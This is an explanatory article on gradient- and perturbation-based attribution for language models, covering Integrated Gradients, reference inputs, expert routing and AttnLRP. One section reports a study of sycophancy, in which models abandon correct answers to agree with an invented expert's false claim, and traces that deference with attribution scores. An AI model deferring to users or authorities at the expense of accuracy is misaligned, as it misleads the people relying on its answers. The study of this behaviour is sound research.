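# Gradient-based and inference-based attribution for the classifications and generated text of large language models

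## What an attribution score measures in a language model

Attribution methods explain a single output of a model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to the output. If a model labels a film review negative, for example, every word of the review gets a score, and software often displays the scores as a heat map over the text. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual interpretation, in which the sign shows whether a word pushed towards or against the output and the absolute size shows how strongly. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls such an explanation local, meaning that it covers one prediction on one input and doesn't explain how the model works in general. Attribution here refers to the influence of the input, not of the training data.

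The two main families of attribution methods are gradient-based and inference-based. Gradient-based methods pass derivatives, or quantities like them, backward through the network from the output to the input. Inference-based methods, also called perturbation-based, change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. Both were developed for classifiers, which return one label, and need adjusting for a model that returns a paragraph.

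### From a film review to a probability

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Only frequent strings get a token of their own. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024) point out in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* that in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, "positive" is one token while the capitalised "Positive" takes two. An attribution method working at this level scores tokens. In the review "Horrific movie, don't see it.", an example from the prompting paper *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), getting a score for "Horrific" may therefore require combining the scores of its pieces.

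The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers learned in training (*d* is 1,024 in the small model Qwen3-0.6B). Gradient-based methods operate on embeddings because derivatives require continuous inputs. There are many points between the vectors for "horrific" and "superb", even though no token lies halfway between the two words. The methods then combine the *d* resulting numbers for each token into one.

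A stack of layers updates the vectors, with each position drawing on the positions before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the last step: the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a matrix and obtains one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and $x$ the input, then

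$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is next-token prediction, and a language model does nothing else. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit has no absolute scale. That detail becomes important once somebody has to choose a number to explain.

### Two ways to classify

Developers can turn such a model into a classifier by replacing its last layer with a classification head, which maps the final vector to one logit per class instead of one per vocabulary token. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) write the head as $z(x) = W s(x) + b$, where $s(x)$ is the vector at the last token and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. They use the last token because each vector depends only on the text up to its position, so only the last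 one can reflect the whole review. The head in *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), a study of small models on multiple-choice tasks, adds only 1,024 parameters to Qwen3-0.6B because it scores each candidate answer with a single learned vector. A classifier can return just a label and a score. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline*, for example, a sentiment classifier labels "I hate this so much!" as NEGATIVE with a score of 0.9994.

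The alternative leaves the model's last layer alone and puts the task into the input. The prompt becomes "Review: Horrific movie, don't see it. Answer:" and the analyst looks up the next-token probabilities of the label words, here "Positive" and "Negative". If every label is a single token, one run is enough. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) gives the standard formula, a softmax restricted to the *K* label tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$:

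$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{z_{t_k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_{t_j}}}.$$

Restricting the sum to the label words can change the probability considerably. Suppose "Negative" has a logit of 4, "Positive" has a logit of 1, and the exponentials of all other tokens' logits add up to 50. "Negative" then has a probability of about 0.51 over the full vocabulary and 0.95 over the two label words. Giovannotti and Gammerman tested both versions on yes/no questions. Attribution scores can differ between the two versions because removing a word that makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "The" lowers the full-vocabulary probability but may not change the two-label one.

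Label words bring complications that a classification head does not. In Llama 2, "Yes" at the start of a word and "Yes" inside a word are separate tokens with separate logits, so the analyst has to choose between them. The instruction and the list of labels are also part of the input, so they can receive attribution too. The order in which a prompt lists the labels can change the classification, according to *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*. A more serious problem is that the label-word probability may not match what the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with full text answers to multiple-choice questions and found that, for models tuned to follow instructions, the probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers. An attribution can therefore explain the label-word probability well without explaining the answer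 that the user sees.

A language model can classify text through a classification head or by writing the label, and neither method is clearly more accurate. On a single-label set of patents, Yousefiramandi and Cooney's best model with a head reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.860, and their best model fine-tuned to write the label reached 0.853, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both methods remain in use, so attribution methods have to handle both.

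### When the output is a text

A classifier has two possible outputs when it judges whether a review is positive or negative, but a model asked an open-ended question about what the reviewer thought can give the same answer in many wordings, such as "The reviewer hated it" or "This is a strongly negative review." Wu and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to extending attribution methods from classifiers to generators, because the probability of any single wording can fall while the meaning of the model's answer stays the same.

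The text also comes out one token at a time. The model computes probabilities for the first token, a decoding rule picks one, the software appends it to the input, and the model runs again. With *x* for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$, the generated prefix, stands for the tokens that the model has already produced. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. People usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum and keep long answers from shrinking towards zero.

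Generation differs from classification in the term $y_{<t}$, because each output token becomes an input to the next prediction. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir." The generated prefix "Le chien est" helps to predict "noir" because it makes an adjective likely, but "black" accounts for the word's meaning. A method that scores the whole input will credit both. Crediting the prefix is not a mistake, since the prefix does affect the next-token prediction, but that credit doesn't measure the prompt's contribution.

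A model's own earlier tokens can receive a large share of the attribution. Nguyen ran a gradient-based method on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, for 120 factual questions with answers of at most 16 tokens. On average, 29% of the total absolute attribution went to the model's own earlier tokens, only 25% to the question and 10% to the system prompt. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the start-of-sequence marker, which carries no content. These shares come from a single method on short answers, and they would presumably change with longer ones.

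### The target score

One run of a language model produces a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and generating an answer of *T* tokens takes *T* predictions. An attribution method cannot use all of these logits at once, so it needs a single number to explain, called the target score.

Gradient-based methods need a single number to explain because a derivative measures how fast one number changes as another changes. A model with many outputs has a separate set of derivatives for each, so the input words can't be ranked until somebody picks one output or combines several. Inference-based methods need a single number because they subtract to compare the output before and after a change, and subtraction is defined for numbers such as 0.95 and 0.60 but not for two paragraphs of text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the function to explain as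 one that returns a single real number, which for a classifier with several classes is the logit of one chosen class. Because the score depends on the chosen class, the word "Horrific" can have a positive score when the target is "Negative" and a negative score when the target is "Positive".

Even for a single token there are several candidates: its logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. These look interchangeable but they are not, as their derivatives with respect to the input show:

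$$\nabla \log p_w = \nabla z_w - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_w = p_w \nabla \log p_w.$$

If an input word raises every logit by the same amount, it gets credit when the target is the logit but none when the target is the log-probability, because it doesn't make the token more likely. The factor $p_w$ in the second equation can change the ranking of input words when a method adds up derivatives over many intermediate inputs, as Nguyen's did, because $p_w$ differs from one input to the next. At a single input, $p_w$ multiplies every derivative equally and the ranking stays the same. In Nguyen's experiment, the three targets gave quite different rankings of the prompt tokens. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. For a task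 with two label words, the difference between their logits is a convenient target because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. For a whole text, the log-probability of the answer is one of several possible targets.

A contribution is always measured against an alternative input. The contribution of "Horrific", for example, can depend on whether it is compared with a blank or with "Superb". Sarpong and Commey call this alternative the reference, and hold that every additive method has one, whether or not its users state it. Common choices include an input of all zeros and an average input. The attribution scores divide up the difference between the target score on the real input and the target score on the reference.

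### What each family has to reach

To compute a gradient, software must hold the model's weights and the intermediate values of the run, and pass derivatives from the target score back to the embeddings. Gradient-based methods can therefore be used only on open-weight models, or by developers on their own closed models. The same limit applies to adding a classification head. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) could add one only to open-weight models, whose internal vectors were accessible.

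One way around the limit is to use another model's gradients. Wu and colleagues wanted attribution scores for ChatGPT's answers but could not get its gradients, so they fed its prompts and answers to the open model Vicuna-7B and computed the gradients there. A detector of false statements built on those scores was right about 70% of the time, against 51% for guessing, so the scores are evidently of some use. But they measure which prompt words affect Vicuna's prediction of ChatGPT's answer, and the experiment cannot show whether the same words affected ChatGPT's own output.

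Inference-based methods need no internals, only the ability to run the model repeatedly. In the simplest case the analyst removes a word and computes

$$a_n = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_n),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the output and $\tilde{x}_n$ the input without word *n*. This takes a run for every word, where a basic gradient takes one run forward and one backward. In exchange, it is a real intervention on the model's input. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading most attribution scores as causal effects, all gradient-based ones included; the warning has less force when somebody has in fact removed the word and looked.

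The formula assumes that the provider reveals probabilities, and not all providers do. A user's 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Another user, in a January 2026 post titled *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reported getting log-probabilities for classification labels only with the reasoning setting at "none", and getting an empty list when also requesting output in a fixed format. These are users' reports, not documentation, and interfaces change often.

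An analyst who can see only the model's text, and not its probabilities, has to construct a target score, for example by measuring how similar the new answer is to the old one. Such a score can miss large changes in probability. If removing "Horrific" cuts the probability of "Negative" from 0.95 to 0.60, the model's most likely answer is still "Negative", and a comparison of the two answers shows no change. Running each version many times and counting the labels reveals the difference, but takes many times as much computation.

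### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A heat map that highlights "Horrific" is plausible because it will convince almost anyone who reads the review. It is unfaithful if deleting "Horrific" barely changes the model's output but deleting "don't" reverses it.

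Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using it would do better at their task because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though none of the highlights reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that neither users' approval nor users' performance can measure faithfulness, and that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness could do harm in a courtroom. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of the reasons for it, may be worse off than one who sees no account.

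Faithful scores can also seem implausible to people. Zhao and colleagues describe a case from Feng and colleagues (2018), who removed words from a question until it made no sense to a person and found that the model became more confident in its original answer, "Colorado Springs experiments". Scores that faithfully reflected the model's dependence on the remaining words would look wrong to most readers. Tests of faithfulness therefore exclude human opinion, typically by erasing the highly scored words and measuring how the target score changes.

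Giving each word its own number in a heat map also means assuming that the words contribute independently of each other, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg note but do not endorse. It fails for "don't see it", because "see it" on its own is a recommendation and counts against the film only when "don't" comes before it. No single number for "see" can be right both with "don't" and without it. Since any explanation simplifies the model in some way like this, Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find inputs on which a given method fails, and they call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

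## Scores from the gradient of the output

Gradient-based methods take derivatives of the target score *F* with respect to the embeddings, since a token cannot change by a small amount. Captum, an open-source attribution library, takes these derivatives just after the embedding lookup and can combine them across dimensions into one score per token (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*).

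Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token *i* and $x_{ij}$ the *j*-th of its *d* numbers. One backward pass gives the derivative $\partial F/\partial x_{ij}$ for every token and every dimension. For a prompt of 100 tokens in Qwen3-0.6B, where *d* is 1,024, this produces 102,400 derivatives, but a heat map uses only 100 scores, one per token.

### Saliency and gradient times input

Saliency takes the length of each token's gradient vector:

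$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2}.$$

Saliency, the length of the gradient, is the fastest rate at which *F* can change when the embedding of token *i* moves a small distance. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as the model's sensitivity to a token, which is different from the token's contribution. A length is never negative, so saliency cannot distinguish a word that supports the label from one that opposes it. The direction of fastest change also does not necessarily lead towards another word in the vocabulary.

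Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$a_i = \nabla_{x_i} F(x) \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

The formula relies on a linear approximation. If *F* kept its slope at *x* all the way to an input of zeros, $F(x) - F(0)$ would equal the sum of the $a_i$. Each $a_i$ therefore estimates how much the target score would fall if its token's embedding were set to zero.

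An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows what information each formula loses. The target is the logit of "Negative" for the review "Horrific movie, don't see it."

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Saliency | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horrific | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| see | (1, 3) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.3 − 1.2 = −1.5 |
| movie | (4, −3) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

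Saliency gives all three words the same score, although "see" counts against the label. Gradient times input gets the signs right but gives "movie" a zero, because the contributions of its two dimensions cancel. That zero is a correct estimate of the effect of shrinking the whole embedding. But *F* is as sensitive to the embedding of "movie" as to that of "Horrific", so the zero is not evidence that the model ignores "movie".

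Both methods rely on the slope at a single point. If the target score has leveled off with respect to a word, that word's gradient is near zero, however much the score would change without it. The linear approximation also fails when words interact. Sarpong and Commey use the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), which can represent two words that matter only in combination. Both derivatives are 1, so gradient times input gives each word a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, but *F* rises only from 0 to 1.

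### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced a method that avoids both problems by collecting gradients along a path. The path is a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input *x*, and the score for one embedding dimension is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - x'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha.$$

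The integral is the average derivative between the reference (α = 0) and the input (α = 1). A token's score $a_i$ is the sum of $\mathrm{IG}_{ij}$ over its *d* dimensions, so opposite signs can cancel here too. For the product of two words with a reference of (0, 0), the derivative with respect to $x_1$ at the point (α, α) is α, which averages to ½. Each word gets ½, so the scores now add up to the correct total of 1.

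The total is correct for any smooth *F*, and the proof is short. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target score at each point of the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Therefore

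$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). If the logit is 3 on the review and 0.5 on the reference, a word with a score of 1 accounts for 40% of the difference. Saliency scores can't be read this way because they have no fixed total.

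Software cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at *m* evenly spaced points:

$$a_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_{ij} - x'_{ij})\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}.$$

Sarpong and Commey point out that integrated gradients with one step and a reference of zeros is the same as gradient times input. In the two-word example, the scores add up to 2 with one step, 1.1 with ten and 1.02 with fifty. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, $F(x) - F(x')$, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum against this difference every time and adding steps if the two aren't close. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the model.

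Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so a method that credited everything to the first token would satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add three requirements. Two models that compute the same function must get the same scores, an input that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their scores. By a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, only methods that integrate gradients along some path meet all four requirements.

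Different paths still split the total differently. In the product example, raising $x_1$ to 1 before changing $x_2$ gives the words scores of 0 and 1. The argument for the straight line is symmetry, since no other single path always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. Most attributions matched rules people had written by hand, such as "how many" indicating a number, but one showed the model using the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. Developers use attributions to find accidental correlations like this one, which accuracy figures do not reveal.

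### Choosing the reference input

The reference determines what the scores explain. If the reference in the product example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the first word gets 0 and the second gets 1, because the reference already contains the first word. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as valid answers to different questions. Analysts can also exclude a token by using its own embedding as its reference. The token then stays the same along the path and gets a score of exactly zero. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with the start and end markers in their translation model.

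"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a reference with a target score near zero and a complete absence of signal. A score near zero is not enough, since a carefully altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and still be full of content. This requirement also suits text classification badly. With two label words, a reference that gives "Negative" a probability near zero gives "Positive" a probability near one, so it is not neutral. The difference between the two logits is a better target in this respect, because its neutral value is zero.

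For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an embedding of length zero should represent no importance. They concede that, unlike a black image in an image model, an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model. Their evidence comes from 2017-era networks, and embedding length may not track importance the same way in current language models.

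Another common choice is the embedding of the padding token, which software uses to bring texts to equal length. This token is a real entry in the vocabulary, but software normally hides padding from the rest of the model, so a sentence made entirely of padding may be as unfamiliar to the model as a row of zeros. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), by Joseph Enguehard, proposes the mask token instead, because models like BERT learn during training to treat it as a missing piece of a sentence. Models trained only to predict the next token usually have no mask token, so they can't use this method.

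### Paths between words

In text, a straight path also passes through vectors that are not token embeddings, such as the midpoint between a zero reference and "Horrific", which has half the values of "Horrific". The model received only rows of the embedding table in training, so its training did not determine how it should respond at that midpoint. Checking completeness does not reveal this problem, because the proof requires *F* to be smooth but does not require the inputs along the path to be meaningful.

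Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Their algorithm starts at the word's embedding and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. Every dimension of the next point on the path has to lie between the word's value and the reference's value. The algorithm keeps the dimensions of the anchor that already do and resets the others to a value 1/*m* of the way from the word to the reference. It then repeats the search from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment, and another picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range. Because the steps are uneven, the score multiplies each gradient by the length of its own step:

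$$a_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^{k})}{\partial x_{ij}}\,\big(x_{ij}^{k+1} - x_{ij}^{k}\big),$$

where $x^k$ is the *k*-th point on the path, counted from the reference.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on sentiment classifiers derived from BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three models that read a whole sentence at once. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.31, compared with 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. They report that their method did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

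The researchers' own control experiment makes the explanation for this improvement less certain. They replaced the search with anchor words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, then measured how far the log-probability of DistilBERT's predicted class fell when padding replaced the top-scored words. On the film reviews of the IMDB dataset, the fall was 0.446 for Integrated Gradients, 0.834 with random anchors and 0.878 with the best version of the search. Random anchors produced about 90% of the gain on IMDB and about 65% on another set of reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes. For these classifiers, most of the improvement seems to come from leaving the straight line rather than from choosing a sensible word to pass through.

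The bent path also makes completeness harder to check. Adding steps to a straight path makes the sum more accurate, but in Sanyal and Ren's algorithm it makes the path longer, taking it past more words, and widens the gap between the sum and the true difference in output. To narrow the gap, they insert midpoints between neighbouring points on the finished path. Three rounds of this cut the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%. The more accurate sum did not produce a better ranking of the words, as the fall in log-probability shrank slightly, from 1.259 to 1.181.

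*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) combines the two approaches. It marks equidistant points on the straight line and replaces each with a nearby vocabulary word, adjusted so that the path still runs steadily from reference to input. Any path that departs from the straight line loses the symmetry guarantee.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* addresses a different fault. Integrated Gradients moves all the words at once, so at the halfway point every word is midway between the reference and its true value, and the sentence no longer means what it did. Enguehard's method moves each word separately along a straight line from the reference while keeping the others at their true values. The moving word's intermediate vectors still match no token.

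Sequential Integrated Gradients moves only word *i* when scoring that word, so by completeness the word's scores over all dimensions add up to $F(x) - F(\tilde{x}_i)$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the sentence with that word replaced by the mask. An analyst can get the same number without computing a gradient, by replacing the word and running the model again. If the analyst sums over dimensions, the method therefore uses extra computation to approximate an inference-based score, apart from any rescaling. Because each word has its own reference, the scores of different words no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and for a fully masked one.

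### How expert routing breaks completeness

The completeness proof assumes that the target score changes without jumps along the path. In a footnote, Sundararajan and colleagues require *F* to be continuous everywhere and to have derivatives at almost every point. The usual components of neural networks meet this condition. For example, a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through, has a kink at zero but no jump.

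Mixture-of-experts models do not satisfy this condition. In these models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest router scores. The layer then combines those experts' outputs using weights derived from the same scores. As an embedding moves along the path, one expert's score can overtake another's, so that the first expert replaces the second. The two have equal weights at that point but different outputs, so the layer's output jumps.

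Gradients do not capture the jump in the target score when the router switches experts. Suppose that the score along a path is α up to the midpoint and α + 2 after it, where α runs from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 on both sides, so the attribution scores add up to 1, but the true difference between the ends is 3. Adding steps does not recover the missing 2, because every step measures the slope on one side of the switch.

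Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, the mixture-of-experts model from the experiment on the model's own earlier tokens. The target was the logit of each generated token and the reference was an embedding of zeros. For each answer Nguyen computed the residual, the part of the change in the target score that the attribution scores fail to account for:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t \left| \sum_i a_i^{(t)} - \big(F_t(x) - F_t(x')\big) \right|}{\sum_t \left| F_t(x) - F_t(x') \right|},$$

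where *t* runs over the generated tokens. A value of zero means that the scores add up exactly, and values above 100% are possible.

When the router could choose experts again at every step, the median residual over 60 questions was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every point on the path used the experts chosen for the real input and only their weights could vary. The median residual fell to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. Freezing lowered the residual for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 at 200. Nothing else differed between the two conditions, so this is good evidence that switching experts causes much of the failure.

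However, jumps alone do not explain the whole pattern. With jumps alone, the gap would settle at a fixed size as the steps got finer, but this one more than doubled and then shrank again, so the sum had evidently not converged at these step counts. Nguyen saw the same instability in pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Some other architectures gave the cleaner result expected from the theory, with a stable gap when the router was free and almost none when it was frozen.

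The remaining 17% has no established cause. Nguyen checked the code on a linear model, where the scores matched the exact answer to within 0.001%, so a programming error is unlikely. The check does not rule out rounding, however. The OLMoE runs used bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, and a deviation of 0.001% is too small for that format, so the check presumably ran at higher precision. Too few steps could also be the cause. Steerling-8B, a model that fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right, makes its discrete choices outside the path, and its residual was still 18% after 256 steps. The 2017 guideline of 20 to 300 steps for an error of 5% does not seem to hold for models of this kind.

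Freezing the routing improves the sum of the scores, but it also means that they explain a slightly different function. The frozen model gives the same output as the real one on the actual input, while at the reference it uses experts that the real router might never have chosen.

Scores can rank tokens usefully even when they fail to sum correctly. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the generated tokens, and the size of the residual was only weakly related to how well the ranking did. But with a residual of 47%, a score cannot be read as a share of the output.

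### An application to sycophantic answers

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with a user or an authority at the expense of accuracy. Counting wrong answers shows how often it happens, but not which part of the prompt is responsible. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, used Integrated Gradients to find out. (Their first author, Hieu Nguyen, is not the Nguyen of the routing experiment.)

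They took 285 four-option questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and added an invented expert to each. The prompt gave the expert's credentials, such as a chair at Stanford, and a false claim of the form "The correct answer is A". Every prompt ended with "My answer is", and the most probable of the four letters counted as the model's answer. Three false claims per question, six arrangements of the prompt and five models of about 8 billion parameters made 25,650 prompts in total. They used no larger models because the repeated passes would have taken too much time and memory.

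The target score was the logit of the chosen letter. For each token the authors added up the Integrated Gradients scores over the embedding dimensions. They then summed the positive token scores separately for the text about the expert, $P_{\text{expert}}$, and for the question with its options, $P_{\text{question}}$, and computed an Authority Share Index:

$$\mathrm{ASI} = \frac{P_{\text{expert}}}{P_{\text{expert}} + P_{\text{question}}}.$$ A value of 0.5 means that the two parts of the prompt pushed equally hard towards the answer.

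The index discards negative scores, which make up about half of all scores. Nguyen and colleagues also tried including them, but positive and negative scores could cancel in the denominator and make the ratio unstable. Discarding the negative scores avoids this but loses completeness, since the remaining scores no longer add up to the change in the logit. The index also leaves out the framing text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first token of the prompt had the highest score in 37% of responses, and in one Qwen3-8B example, an opening "The" scored three times as high as any other token.

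In 29 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt arrangement, the index was higher when the model agreed with the expert than when it gave the correct answer, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The difference was largest in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct and weak in both versions of Llama 3.1, where it was significant in only half the arrangements. For four of the five models, the claim accounted for a larger share of the positive scores within the text about the expert in sycophantic answers than in correct ones. The authors conclude that models respond more to the assertion than to the credentials.

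This conclusion may overstate the role of authority. The target is the logit of the letter that the model chose, and the expert's claim names that letter only when the answer is sycophantic. A model that tends to repeat a letter stated in the prompt would show the same pattern, including the larger share for the claim, whoever made the claim. Comparing these prompts with ones that attribute "The correct answer is A" to nobody would help separate deference from copying. Nguyen and colleagues also do not state their reference input or number of steps, and they report no check of completeness, so it is hard to judge how accurate the underlying scores are.

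The researchers then used the scores to change the models' behaviour. For each sycophantic answer, they replaced the five highest-scored tokens with padding and recorded how the model's internal vector changed at the last position. They averaged these changes into a single steering vector and applied it while the model was answering. Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations, with the largest drop, from 96% to 25%, in Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct.

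The best sycophancy rate for four of the five models was between 24% and 26%, about what chance would produce. A model that ignored the prompt and always answered "C" would match the expert's wrong claim about a quarter of the time. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the convergence as a shared internal state in which the model hardly defers to authority, but the sycophancy rate alone cannot show whether the steered models resisted the expert or lost the ability to answer the question.

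## Backward passes with changed rules or attention weights

Integrated Gradients compensates for unreliable gradients by averaging many of them. Other methods instead replace an operation's derivative with a rule for dividing up its output, or combine gradients with attention. Like the methods of the previous section, they need the model's weights and internal values.

### Why plain gradients are noisy

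The gradient at the embeddings is a product of slopes from dozens of layers. A small change to the input alters all those slopes, so in a deep network two nearly identical inputs can have almost unrelated gradients. Researchers call this gradient shattering, and Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) blame it in *AttnLRP* for the noisy scores that gradient times input gives in deep models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) also say in *Jacobian Scopes* that plain saliency maps are often noisy. Much of the work on this problem concerns image models, where noise is easy to see. In text, noise would appear as high scores on commas and function words, which are harder to recognize as noise because a model may really depend on those tokens.

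Normalisation layers cause a systematic error in gradient times input. These layers rescale a transformer's internal vectors to a standard size, so doubling a vector before this step does not change the result. Gradient times input uses the slope to estimate the effect of shrinking the vector to zero, but the slope in that direction is zero. The scores that pass through the layer therefore add up to zero, whatever the layer contributed.

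Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified normalisation layers and attention heads as the places where gradient times input fails to preserve the total. For example, suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so that its first output is 0.6. The derivatives of that output are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient times input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0 instead of 0.6. They correct this in normalisation layers by treating the divisor as a constant. With the 5 fixed, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

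### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, starts with the target score at the output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share, called its relevance, among the neurons below that, and continues down to the embeddings. The conservation rule requires every layer to have the same total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{\,l-1} = \sum_j R_j^{\,l},$$

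where $R_j^{\,l}$ is the relevance of neuron *j* in layer *l*. Many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy this rule, so each type of operation needs a rule of its own. AttnLRP is a set of such rules for transformers.

For a linear layer, in which neuron *j* computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j.$$

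If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive 3 and −1. The small number ε prevents division by a number close to zero. Without it, contributions of 6 and −5.99 would turn a relevance of 1 into 600 and −599, which satisfies conservation but is useless as an explanation. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) reports that relevance values can grow in this way at skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Using ε limits this growth, but a small part of the total relevance is lost.

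Activation functions that act on one number at a time pass their relevance down unchanged, and AttnLRP treats normalisation layers the same way. Attention is harder because each head contains a softmax and two matrix products. The first product compares each position's query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can attend to. The softmax turns these similarities into attention weights, and the second product uses the weights to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors, which is the head's output.

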